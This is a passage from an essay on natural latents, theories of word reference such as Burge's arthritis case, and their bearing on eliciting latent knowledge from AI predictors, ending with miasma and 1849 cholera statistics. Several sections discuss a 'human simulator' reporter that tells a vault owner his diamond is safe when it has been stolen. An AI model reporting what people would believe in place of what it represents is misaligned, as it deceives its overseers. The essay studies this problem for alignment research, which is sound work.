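The mathematical version comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. Two conditions on a latent variable Λ matter here:

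- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once you know Λ, seeing X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent meets both conditions. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading anywhere in the container, and given the temperature, knowing the positions of the molecules in one part doesn't help predict the positions of those in a distant part.

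Most interesting cases meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The redundancy error is the entropy H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂), roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions that someone who has seen X₁ (or X₂) would still need to ask to find out Λ. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other once Λ is known.

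*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* explains that their earlier work used a weaker form of redundancy. It required only that the data give about as much information about the latent variable when any one part is left out. For example, 999 rolls of a die are about as good as 1,000 for estimating its bias. This condition covers more cases, but the error bound they proved for many separate parts grows with the number of parts. Grouping the rolls into two halves usually gives a much better bound.

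### A die rolled 2,000 times

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses the example of a biased die that someone rolls in two batches of 1,000. As a numerical example, suppose a factory makes three kinds of die in equal quantities. The first is fair, the second lands on six in 30% of rolls, and the third lands on one in 30% of rolls. On the two loaded kinds, each of the other five faces comes up in 14% of rolls.

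In 1,000 rolls, a fair die shows about 167 sixes and the die that favours six shows about 300. Someone who has seen only one half of the rolls can use a simple rule: if more than 230 are sixes, the die favours six; if more than 230 are ones, it favours one; otherwise it is fair. This rule goes wrong less than once in a million times, so the two halves almost always give the same answer. Given the kind of die, the halves are also independent. The kind of die is therefore very nearly a natural latent, but other variables one might use to describe the rolls are not:

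| Candidate latent variable | Are the halves independent given it? | Can someone work it out from either half? |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of die | Yes | Yes, almost always |
| A full record of the first 1,000 rolls | Yes | No |
| Whether the die is loaded | No | Yes, almost always |

The record of the first 1,000 rolls mediates trivially, since someone who has it learns nothing from seeing those rolls. But it contains more than 2,500 bits, and the second half reveals almost none of them. "Whether the die is loaded" can be learned from either half, but it does not mediate. Someone who knows only that the die is loaded, and then sees 300 sixes in the first half, will expect about 300 in the second, so the halves are still linked.

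The bias of an ordinary die could be anything, and 1,000 rolls determine the chance of a six only to within about one percentage point. The natural latent is the bias to roughly this precision, because nobody's data determine it more precisely.

The man who wondered whether his neighbour was at home had a model in which "at home" mediates exactly between the lamp and the car. But seeing only one of them leaves most of his uncertainty about whether she is in. Of the 1 bit he started with, about 0.60 bits remain if he sees only the lamp, and 0.81 bits if he sees only the car. Nothing here guarantees that another model of the house contains the variable.

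### Why any mediator determines a redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that if one latent variable mediates between X₁ and X₂, and a second can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, then the first determines the second. They picture the mediator as a pipe that carries all the information passing between X₁ and X₂. If the same information is available at both ends, it must have gone through the pipe.

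The exact case has a short proof. Let Bob's variable Λ be the mediator and Alice's variable Λ′ the redundant one. Once the value of Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal Λ′, so they always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. For example, if each were equally likely to be "fair" or "loaded", they would disagree half the time. So Λ′ has just one possible value for each value of Λ, which means Bob's variable determines Alice's.

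In the approximate case the errors add up. Write I(A; B | C) for the information that A and B carry about each other when C is known. An argument in the style of *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a comment on the theorem, goes like this:

```
H(Λ′ | Λ)      =  H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁)  +  I(Λ′ ; X₁ | Λ)

H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁)  ≤  H(Λ′ | X₁)
               ≤  redundancy error

I(Λ′ ; X₁ | Λ) ≤  I(X₁ ; X₂ | Λ)  +  H(Λ′ | X₂)
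               ≤  mediation error  +  redundancy error
```

So Bob's variable leaves at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, in bits, of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell calculate this for a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. Her two answers usually match, but they may not if the coin is close to even. The redundancy error is about 0.058 bits and the mediation error is zero, so the coin's bias determines Carol's answer to within about 0.12 bits. (A fair coin's next flip would be a full bit.)

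For the lamp and the car, the same sum gives 0.60 + 0.81 = 1.41 bits. "At home" contains only 1 bit, so the bound is useless.

If Alice's variable meets both conditions, Bob's only has to mediate for hers to be a function of his. For example, if Bob had kept the whole record of the first 1,000 rolls, he could count the sixes and ones and tell Alice which kind of die it was. If Bob's variable also meets both conditions, each variable determines the other, so the two are the same up to relabelling.

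Alice cannot get this guarantee from a weaker condition. Bob may use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each mediates trivially. If Alice's variable has to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

### From dice to trees

Ordinary trees only roughly resemble the die. Suppose a wood contains oaks and birches, and X₁ and X₂ are a leaf and a piece of bark from one tree. Either is enough to tell an oak from a birch, so the species is redundant. It also explains most of what the leaf and bark have in common. But a disease could both discolour the leaf and split the bark, so the two might still be linked after you know the species. Adding "diseased" to the variable would remove this link, but perhaps nobody can diagnose the disease from a single leaf. In that case there may be no natural latent, or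 only a rough one. Wentworth and Lorell accept that many sets of data have none.

Wentworth's remark about the alien suggests a different choice of data, with one large group of trees as X₁ and another as X₂. The latent variable would then be a collection of general facts, such as that trees have woody trunks, grow taller over many years, and fall if you cut through the base. An observer could learn these facts from either group, and once they knew them, they would learn little more about one group by examining the other. In much the same way, an observer could learn the bias of a die from either half of the rolls.

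Christiano and colleagues could not say why a function from the predictor's variables to human ones should exist, but there is a reason when the human concept is a natural latent. If the predictor forecasts the same observations as people do, and its variables account for how those observations are related, then some function of its variables gives the value of the human variable. This would hold despite an ontology mismatch, whether the predictor stored electron densities or anything else.

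But this guarantees only that the function exists. The function may be long or hard to find, so a reporter might still need the long list of cell patterns that made an honest reporter complex in the Game of Life. The guarantee also doesn't make gradient descent favor that function over the human simulator.

It is also unclear how much of everyday language the theory covers. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), written by someone who had recently begun studying the theory, complains that the standard examples are inadequate and that their links to the mathematics are too hand-wavy. Chairs are a plausible problem case. A stool, a rocking chair and an airline seat have little in common physically except that one person can sit on them, which may not be the kind of shared structure that a dog or a gas has. Wentworth and Lorell raise a related puzzle about colour in *A Robust Natural Latent Over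 A Mixed Distribution*. The redness of a marker may be a natural latent over the marker's parts, and the redness of a car over the car's parts, but something further has to make them the same redness.

Concepts also overlap, and a single latent variable cannot represent "oak", "tree" and "plant" at once. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows many latent variables, each attached to exactly the observations it influences. *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that agreement between natural latents is a special case of agreement between condensations. The general guarantee is weaker, so determining Alice's variable for "oak" might require Bob's variables for "tree" and "plant" as well as his variable for "oak".

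### When the models disagree slightly

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else, so an AI that is better than people at forecasting the weather could still share their concept of a tree. But ELK is mostly about cases in which the AI knows something relevant that people don't. Suppose that X₁ is tonight's footage from the vault and X₂ is what the owner would feel if he reached for the pedestal. If the footage shows a diamond, the owner expects that he would feel one, whereas the predictor expects that he would feel an empty pedestal. They disagree about how the observations that the concept is supposed to connect are related, so the theorem doesn't apply.

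*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, by Wentworth and Lorell, gives an example in which a small disagreement between two models leads to very different natural latents. X₁ and X₂ are strings of a million bits. Alice thinks they are almost certainly unrelated, with one chance in 2⁵⁰ that they are identical. Bob thinks they are almost certainly identical, with one chance in 2⁵⁰ that they are unrelated. Alice's natural latent is empty, because the strings share practically no information in her model, and Bob's is the whole string. Their latents differ by a million bits, although about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to turn one view into the other.

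This may not be a defect. A short, decisive experiment can change how scientists divide up a whole subject, and we wouldn't expect their concepts to survive unchanged. For ELK, though, it means that an AI with a little extra evidence might divide up a situation in a way that people's concepts don't fit.

Even when two models' predictions agree exactly, their variables can disagree about rare cases. The resident thought that one reservoir in a thousand might contain a different liquid from her past samples. A variable for the role of water and a variable for its composition would differ only in those cases, so knowing one would leave at most about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the other. For most purposes they are the same variable, but they give opposite answers about the reservoir she is asking about. An error measured in bits is an average, so it can be small even when the variables disagree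 completely about an unusual case. This seems to me the main reason natural latents can explain our agreement about ordinary water without settling the Twin Earth case.

Wentworth and Lorell's earlier paper used "stochastic" natural latents, which can contain random noise unrelated to the data. In 2025 they thought they had proved that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a noise-free one does too, with a somewhat larger error. According to an update to the forum version of *Natural Latents*, the proof had a fatal flaw, and about a year later they announced a new proof. The theorem about mediators doesn't depend on this result, but the result affects how often the theorem applies.

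### What a word attaches to

Wentworth and Lorell extend the idea to language in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*. Carol is telling a story and says that the fox jumped. Alice and Bob hear the words, and each sets some variable in their own model. On Wentworth and Lorell's account, the meaning of the words is this mental content, provided that Alice's content matches Bob's closely enough for them to communicate. Wentworth and Lorell therefore need to know which variables in one person's model can be matched with variables in another's.

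Children can learn a new word from a few examples, sometimes from one. If a child saw a million bits of visual input and treated every yes-or-no function of that input as a possible meaning, there would be 2^(2^1,000,000) candidates. Singling one out would take 2^1,000,000 bits of information, which is vastly more than the number of atoms in the known universe. Children must therefore narrow down the candidates before they hear the word. Natural latents could be the candidates that remain. If a child has already sorted the world into trees, dogs and so on, a single example of each may be enough to learn the words.

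They tested a simple version on a standard dataset of about 150 iris flowers, with four measurements for each. They ran the same clustering algorithm twice from different starting points and called the runs "Alice" and "Bob". Each run assigned every flower to a cluster, and the cluster label stood for the word's meaning. A label contained about 1.57 bits. From the redundancy errors, they calculated that Bob's label should leave at most 0.37 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, and Alice's at most 0.44 bits about Bob's. The uncertainty they measured was 0.22 bits in both directions.

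This is a decent match, but the test was easy because Alice and Bob used the same algorithm on the same flowers and took the same four measurements. An alien might not measure petals at all. The calculation also ignores that the two runs made slightly different predictions about new flowers. Wentworth and Lorell know that they have assumed a shared set of features. To avoid this, they would prefer to start from which things are near each other in space and time. Wentworth is usually willing to assume that different agents agree about that.

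### Millikan on real kinds

The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains the same agreement without requiring mental content to match. A forester recognises oaks by their bark, a child by the shape of the leaves, and a blind man by the acorns under his feet. On her externalist account, they are all talking about oaks because oaks are a real kind. Oaks inherit their bark, leaves and acorns from common ancestors, so many different methods identify the same trees. None of these methods defines the word "oak", and speakers don't have to teach new learners a common one.

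Millikan's real kinds fit the mathematics of natural latents well. A kind that people can recognise in several independent ways satisfies redundancy, and the reason its members are alike mediates between their features. Many natural latents could exist because of real kinds, and people who track those kinds could represent them in their models as natural latents.

The accounts differ about speakers who know very little about the things they name. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, so his model had no variable that separated them. On Wentworth and Lorell's account, it is hard to see how "elm" and "beech" could have had different meanings for him, though they did for a botanist. Millikan's account allows the meanings to differ, because she thinks a speaker's knowledge of elms does not fix what "elm" refers to. She also thinks reflection cannot reveal the meanings of basic empirical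 words, since those meanings don't consist of rules in speakers' heads. She would therefore presumably give little weight to surveys about Twin Earth.

"Tree" is an awkward case for externalists who rely on hidden natures, because trees are not a single branch of plant evolution. An oak is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine, and plants have evolved the tree form many times. So if someone learned the word from oaks and pines, any ancestor her samples share is also an ancestor of plants that are not trees. The pattern Wentworth had in mind, a tall woody plant with a trunk, still supports predictions. "Oak" is the better example of a word on which both theories agree, while "tree" may fit the latent-variable view slightly better.

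An honest AI can say "yes" when someone points at an oak or a pine and asks whether it is a tree. If they point at a banana plant, which can be as tall as a tree but has no woody trunk, a plain yes or no would hide this mix of features, so the AI can say which of the usual ones are missing.

### Do different learners end up with the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell believe that convergence is already the normal outcome. Their evidence is that children learn words quickly, that researchers find interpretable features inside neural networks, and that engineers can sometimes merge separate networks into one that works. They also cite Huh, Cheung and colleagues, who argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks are converging on a common way of representing the world.

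Studies of this sort usually compare how two networks represent the same inputs. A network converts each input into a long list of numbers. If inputs that get similar lists in one network also get similar lists in the other, the two networks have similar representations, even though their individual numbers mean different things. Finding this in networks with different designs is some evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

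Agreement between networks is weaker evidence about reference. Two networks trained only on photographs could agree perfectly in grouping diamonds with good copies, and neither would have a variable for whether a stone is real. Networks also learn from overlapping collections of pictures and text that people have selected and described, so a shared variable for trees might come from the trees or from the way people write about them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need networks trained on data that people had not sorted or labelled, such as raw instrument readings.

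The comparison also cannot show whether networks track the diamond in the vault or only people's beliefs about it, because two networks that both predict people's beliefs could match each other every night, including the night of the theft.

Correct answers have a similar weakness. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that many tests for language models were written for people. People misunderstand concepts in familiar ways that the questions can catch, so a good score shows that a person understands the concept. It shows the same for a model only if the model's misunderstandings are like ours. This condition is hard to meet in ELK. An AI that tracked trees in terms of electron densities would probably make few human mistakes, and no examiner would have thought to test for the mistakes it did make.

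## Arthritis in the thigh: whose model counts

A man who has had arthritis in his hands and ankles for years wakes up with pain in his thigh. He asks an AI, "Has my arthritis spread to my thigh?" Suppose the AI predicts his scans and blood tests using a far more detailed model of his body than any doctor has. The model correctly represents that the immune disorder that makes his ankles sore is now inflaming a muscle in his thigh.

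Doctors use "arthritis" only for inflammation of the joints, so they would say nobody can have it in the thigh. The man doesn't know this. He and his doctors use the same word for two different patterns in the world, both of them real. The AI has to decide whose use counts.

### Burge's argument

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, developed the case in three steps:

1. A patient who is rational and speaks English well has many true beliefs about his arthritis. He knows that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He also believes that it has reached his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. He is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
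2. Now imagine that his life had gone exactly the same way up to the moment when he speaks to the doctor. He has the same diseases and pains, hears the same words and says the same things to himself. But in this community, doctors, dictionaries and informed laypeople also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.
3. In the second community, the word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, and the man knows no other word that does. It is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion, so he has no beliefs about arthritis at all. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, and it is true.

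The man's body and experiences are the same in both situations, but his beliefs differ. Burge concludes that the content of a person's beliefs depends partly on how other people use words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this position social externalism.

The Twin Earth case depends on a difference in the liquid, whereas here the same diseases exist in both situations and affect the man in the same way. So it isn't enough to say that "arthritis" refers to whatever ailment causes him to use the word. An externalist who wants to distinguish the two situations has to say that reference also depends on other speakers.

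### Relying on experts

Putnam's inability to tell elms from beeches raises the same issue. He could still use both words because other people can tell the trees apart. Under what he called the division of linguistic labour, only some speakers know how to recognise the things a word applies to, and the rest rely on them. Someone buying a gold ring doesn't need to know how to test for gold, as long as someone else does. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can use.

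However, experts may both know more about things and decide what words cover. An expert who mistakes an elm for a beech is wrong about a tree. If all the doctors extended "arthritis" to thighs, they would be changing what the word covers, and nobody could show they were wrong by examining thighs. The patient relies on his doctors both to know better than he does what is happening in his body and to decide which conditions to call arthritis. The AI in this example knows more than the doctors about his body, but that gives it no authority over the word.

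### Three ways to answer the patient

If "arthritis" names the patient's own latent variable, it stands for the ailment in his ankles, wherever in the body it occurs. His thigh has the same ailment, so he has arthritis there. If the word names the rheumatologists' variable, he doesn't. He also doesn't if it names a variable in his model for "whatever doctors call arthritis", since his doctors don't apply the word to thighs.

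| What "arthritis" names | Our community | Community with the wider use |
|---|---|---|
| The ailment in the patient's ankles, wherever it occurs | Yes | Yes |
| The local rheumatologists' variable | No | Yes |
| "Whatever doctors call arthritis" | No | Yes |
| (Human simulator, for comparison) | Yes | Yes |

Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone who labels the data shares one Bayes net, an informal combination of many people's. This does little harm in the vault example, because people largely agree about diamonds. But suppose that 1,000 people label the question about the thigh, that ten of them are rheumatologists, and that 60% of the other 990 misunderstand "arthritis" as the patient does. Then 594 people answer "yes" and 406 answer "no". A combination that weighted everyone equally would contain the patient's mistake, while one that always adopted the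 rheumatologists' answer would already include a rule about when to defer.

Burge's patient makes the choice easier by giving up his belief as soon as the doctor corrects him, which suggests he wanted to use the word as doctors do. A more stubborn patient might say, "I don't care what you call it, I'm asking about the thing I have in my ankles." The AI should tell him yes. Since it may not know which kind of patient it has, it can say that the disorder behind his arthritis is now inflaming a muscle in his thigh, and that doctors would not call this arthritis. Even the stubborn patient needs to know how doctors use the word, because he will have to describe his illness to a pharmacist.

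### A variable for what doctors mean

The third row of the table seems to show how someone who holds the latent-variable view can accept Burge's verdict. Both patients have the same net, which includes a variable for what doctors mean by "arthritis". That variable has a different value in each community, just as the variable for the composition of past samples had different values on Earth and Twin Earth.

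Suppose the patient is 80% sure that the ailment in his ankles has reached his thigh, and 95% sure that doctors would call this arthritis. He puts the probability that he has arthritis in his thigh at 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%. If the AI shows him for certain that the ailment has reached his thigh, his estimate rises to 95%. If he then looks up "arthritis" in a dictionary, it falls to about zero. So true information about his body makes him more confident of a false belief, because his mistake is about how doctors use the word.

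O'Madagain, in *Outsourcing Concepts*, describes this as the standard way to make sense of deference, and names John Searle, David Lewis, Frank Jackson and David Chalmers as proponents. O'Madagain calls it the metalinguistic account, because the patient's thought turns out to be partly about a word. Most of the objections concern this feature, and some go back to Burge:

- The patient may insist that he was thinking about his disease and had no interest in labels.
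- A young child can learn from her parents that the stove runs on gas, without being able to identify gas and without having a concept of meaning.
- The doctor rejects the very thing the patient believes. If his belief is about whatever the experts mean by "arthritis", then hers must be too, and it seems absurd that she would think of arthritis as whatever she herself means by the word.
- Trusting what somebody said is often of no use without understanding it. Suppose that a reliable neighbour says in Uzbek that artichokes cure arthritis, and a listener who knows no Uzbek believes that whatever she said is true. He has a belief about her words, but it won't lead him to buy artichokes.

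The first two objections are weaker against Wentworth's version of the view. A variable in a net doesn't have to be something a person can put into words, and a child's model might include a link from her parents' use of "gas" to a hidden feature of the stove. The objection about the doctor assumes that two people who disagree must share exactly the same thought, but Wentworth and Lorell require only that the two people's variables match closely enough for them to communicate. The Uzbek case is harder, because it shows that a pointer to someone else's meaning isn't always enough to have the concept. The patient knows a lot about arthritis besides what doctors call it, and any good account of his model has to include this knowledge.

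O'Madagain prefers to treat other people's knowledge as an extension of one's own mind. The idea is modelled on a thought experiment by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which a man named Otto writes directions in a notebook and uses it as other people use memory. In the same way, a patient could store his knowledge of what "arthritis" means in his doctor's head. On this account, the doctor's model is partly the patient's, which complicates the question of whose model counts.

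Adding the variable for what doctors mean saves part of the latent-variable view. The reporter has to learn from the patient's model that he defers, and to whom, since it couldn't learn this from studying thighs or dictionaries. But if that variable is needed, the patient's model does not determine the answer by itself. Someone could have a complete description of his brain, examine his thigh, and still not know whether his belief about it was true. This is most of what Burge wanted to show.

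If the patient defers to his doctor about what "arthritis" means, and she defers to rheumatologists, the rheumatologists still need a concept of their own. For arthritis, they have a definition. But when experts have only a few samples and a theory about them, the question returns of whether the concept refers to something in the world or to a variable in a model, and the model is now the experts' instead of the patient's.

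### Is the patient wrong about the disease or the word?

Many philosophers accept Burge's story but deny that the man has a false belief about arthritis as doctors understand it. McKinsey (1993), in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, points out that the man surely doesn't believe he has an inflammation of the joints in his thigh, since that would be absurd. McKinsey argues that the man thinks of a certain condition as "what doctors mean by 'arthritis'" and believes he has that condition in his thigh. In the other community, the same description picks out a wider group of ailments.

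This explanation also covers a case in which no public word exists. Suppose a researcher named Arthur has identified arthritis but hasn't named it or published anything. He describes the condition to his friend Oscar, a hypochondriac, who says, "I'll bet that's what I've got in my thigh." Oscar can have this mistaken belief without belonging to a community that has a word for the disease, because he can think of it as the one that Arthur studies.

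McKinsey also argues that Burge's case shows at most that other people's usage matters for someone who doesn't fully understand a word. Suppose the Society of Rheumatologists votes to apply "arthritis" to any rheumatoid ailment, and everybody hears the news that night except one man, who already knew the old definition and is asleep. It would be absurd to say that he wakes up without his concept of arthritis.

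An AI that always used the latest medical meaning would misunderstand this man. If he asked the next morning whether a friend with a sore thigh had arthritis, the AI would say yes, and he would conclude that something was wrong with her joints. Externalists can reply that reference changes slowly, but they would have to say how long the change takes.

McKinsey defends internalism, the view that inner states fix the identity of beliefs, but he agrees with Burge about what the patient refers to, so the AI should answer no on either account. It should answer yes only if the patient's concept is independent of the doctors' usage, as Gabriel Segal argues in *A Slim Book about Narrow Content* (2000). On Segal's view, the patient has his own concept, which covers the ailment in his thigh, so he believed something true and expressed it with a word that his doctor uses differently. When the doctor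 corrects him, he adopts a new concept.

Noam Chomsky rejects Burge's starting point more thoroughly. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) summarise his view that the meanings of words in a public language are only projections of meanings in each speaker's private language, which an innate language faculty heavily constrains. On this view, "what 'arthritis' means in English" is a rough summary of what the word means in many private languages, and it cannot make any of them incorrect.

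These defences of individual concepts explain why a stubborn patient is entitled to his own meaning. They fit Burge's patient less well, because he reacts as if he had been wrong, not as if he had merely chosen an unusual word. An individualist can say the patient learned that he and his doctor had been talking about different things. But then the doctor's "You can't have arthritis there" didn't contradict him, although both of them thought it did.

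### Do an AI's own words refer?

If other people can give the patient's word a meaning he doesn't fully grasp, perhaps they can do the same for an AI's words. Sceptics argue that a language model's words can't refer to anything if it has learned only from text, because it has never seen or tasted an apple and the way symbols are arranged doesn't reveal what they stand for.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer with a comparison. Some ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student, reads the same sentence in a one-sentence article and sends it in a text message. The ants' trail doesn't mean anything. Luke's message makes a false claim about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Gödel proved the theorem. Luke knows nothing else about Peano, but his word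 refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model trained on the article would get the word from the same source.

On this account, the main question is whether language models belong to the community. Mandelkern and Linzen take the models' ordinary-looking conversation as some evidence that they do, but don't claim to have a decisive argument. They allow that a speaker may need to intend to use words as others do, though this intention must be simple enough for a child to have. They leave open whether models can have it.

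They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. When he writes about Peano, most people would probably say that he refers to Peano. This is a good reason to think that reference doesn't require sensory contact with the world. But Izzy is human, and a sceptic could say he has intentions that a model lacks.

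Ostertag replies in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) by asking why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Every sample of water in the word's history also contained oxygen, so that history doesn't distinguish the two. Perhaps the rest of us defer to chemists, who use "water" only for pure H2O, at least when talking science. But their usage varies even then. A chemist who needs a warm water bath will accept ordinary water, while one studying the effects of isotopes may not.

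ARC met the same difficulty with a single camera. Something has to select one cause out of many, and for human speakers the obvious candidate is what they are trying to talk about. This favours the latent-variable view, at least to the extent that causal history can't settle reference without something in the speaker's model. Ostertag accepts that language models' words could refer if the models have the right intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

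Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further and argue that the outputs of language models have no meaning. When a person says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention settles whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. Even borrowing a name requires an intention. Kripke remarked that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would no longer be using it for the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models are built only to predict tokens, the short strings into which software divides text, and that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whatever it means.

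This last point is true of a model's initial encoding of a word, but later layers combine that encoding with the surrounding text, so they can represent the two kinds of bat differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language with the same sentences as English, in the same proportions, but with very different meanings. Training on that language would produce the same model. They take this to show that models aren't sensitive to meaning, but Burge's patient would also have had the same brain in a community that meant something else by "arthritis". If that doesn't make his words meaningless, it can't by itself make a model's words meaningless.

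The debate remains open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists two alternatives to the argument from community. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Ellie Pavlick thinks researchers should settle the matter by examining models' representations. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that a model may inherit a connection to earlier human uses of a word, but objects that the externalist account is still incomplete.

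### Why reference is not enough for ELK

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, that does little to solve ELK. Luke's word refers to Peano, and what he says is still false. When the human simulator tells the owner of the vault that the diamond is safe, its word "diamond" may well refer to diamonds, thanks to centuries of human talk about them. But it bases its answer on what the owner would believe, so it can say this when the diamond has been stolen. The owner loses the diamond whether the output is a false report, as Mandelkern and Linzen's view implies, or a meaningless one into which he has read a false report, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view implies.

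The owner needs an answer that depends on what the predictor represents about the stone. A fuel gauge's reading depends on the fuel in this way, even though the gauge uses no words.

Deferring to experts doesn't create this dependence either. A gemmologist knows better than the owner what counts as a diamond, but a picture in front of the camera would fool her too. A reporter that predicted her opinion would use the word "diamond" correctly and still report that the stone was safe when it wasn't.

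The question about the thigh is a poor test of a reporter for the same reason. In the doctors' sense of "arthritis", the answer is no whatever is happening in the man's leg, so a reporter could answer correctly from a dictionary, without using the predictor. A better question is whether his arthritis has reached his knee, asked before he can feel any symptoms there. If the reporter says yes, researchers could edit the predictor's state, as in the Game of Life, to represent a healthy knee and see whether the answer changes to no.

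## Miasma: a false theory of something real

The man with the sore thigh could rely on doctors who knew what arthritis was. But until late in the nineteenth century, doctors often blamed epidemics on miasma, a poison in the air that came from rotting matter. The experts' theory was wrong too, but something really was making people fall ill together.

### Ten guests at a party

Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that miasma causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. Ten people fall ill after a party. Miasma is the only explanation these people have for the cluster, so they ask the AI whether miasma was present. ARC's intuition is that it should say yes. In a second version, a bioterrorist poisons everyone on the guest list. People would infer miasma again, but this time the AI should say no.

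| What "miasma" names | Guests caught a virus | Guests were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous air from rotting matter | No | No |
| Whatever usually makes people who gather fall ill together | Yes | No |
| Anything that makes people who gathered fall ill | Yes | Yes |
| (Human simulator, for comparison) | Yes | Yes |

The second row gives ARC's answers, which draw on both theories of reference. The virus isn't in people's model. It counts as miasma because it caused the clusters of illness that people have been attributing to miasma, which is an externalist reason. But many things help to cause such clusters. The invitations were a cause of all ten illnesses, since without them nobody would have come. Invitations don't count as miasma because people use "miasma" to explain why being near others makes someone ill, and the AI can learn that only from their model.

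The model also explains why the poisoner doesn't count. Miasma would endanger someone who comes uninvited but not an invited guest who stays at home, while the poisoner does the opposite. His victims match the usual pattern only because he chose them from a list of people who had been in the same place, and ARC describes the match as a coincidence.

But Christiano and colleagues would never accept a case about miasma as a compelling counterexample to a training method, because people's model of miasma isn't rich enough for statements about it to be unambiguous. Working out what the AI should say would be a philosophical problem rather than a machine learning one. So miasma falls outside narrow elicitation, which also doesn't require the AI to explain viruses.

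That is a fair rule for judging training methods, but flu makes the example look easier than it is. Flu spreads partly through the air, so people who opened the windows to let out the miasma would do themselves some good. With cholera, the theory was wrong about how the disease spread.

### A law of cholera

The cholera epidemic of 1849 killed 53,293 people in England. William Farr, who compiled the national death statistics at the General Register Office, thought, like most doctors of the time, that the matter causing epidemics entered the body mainly through the lungs. Rotting matter was most plentiful on the low, damp banks of the Thames, so he expected the poison in the air to thin out at a regular rate with height above the river.

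The deaths in London fitted this expectation remarkably well. Farr, in *Report on the Mortality of Cholera in England, 1848-49*, concluded that elevation had a more constant relation with cholera deaths than any other known element. Eyler (2001), in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies*, gives the formula:

C = C′ × (e′ + a) / (e + a)

Here C and C′ are the deaths per 10,000 people in two districts, e and e′ are the districts' average heights in feet above the high-water mark of the Thames, and a is a constant, 12.8. If 174 people in 10,000 die at the high-water mark, the formula predicts 174 × 12.8 / 112.8, or about 20, at 100 feet. Farr's full comparison was:

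| Height (feet) | Predicted deaths per 10,000 | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 177 |
| 10 | 99 | 102 |
| 30 | 53 | 65 |
| 50 | 34 | 34 |
| 70 | 27 | 27 |
| 90 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 17 |
| 350 | 6 | 7 |

A formula chosen to fit one epidemic may fail on the next, but this one did fairly well. Early in the following outbreak, a medical notice titled *Mortality from Cholera Influenced by Elevation* (1854) reported London's death rates by height. Taking the middle of each band as its height, and the lowest band as the starting point, Farr's formula with the old constant gives these figures:

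| Height (feet) | Predicted deaths per 100,000 | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | (starting point) | 31 |
| 20–40 | 17 | 16 |
| 40–60 | 11 | 11 |
| 60–80 | 9 | 4 |
| 80–100 | 7 | 3 |

Marylebone, at 100 feet, was the one clear exception, with 13 deaths per 100,000. After the outbreak, *Results of the Cholera in 1854* remarked that a life insurer could have used the 1849 figures to set its premiums for 1854, charging £12 to insure £1,000 on someone living below 20 feet and £2 on someone living above 100. *Law of Cholera* (1854) quotes the health officer of Liverpool as saying that grouping the districts there by height also pointed to a relation between height and cholera deaths.

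### The water companies

John Snow, a London doctor, started from the symptoms. Cholera begins in the gut, without the general illness that comes first in a fever. In *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (1856), he reasons that the patient must have swallowed something that multiplies in the gut and passes out to infect others. Sewage in drinking water would then spread the disease across a city.

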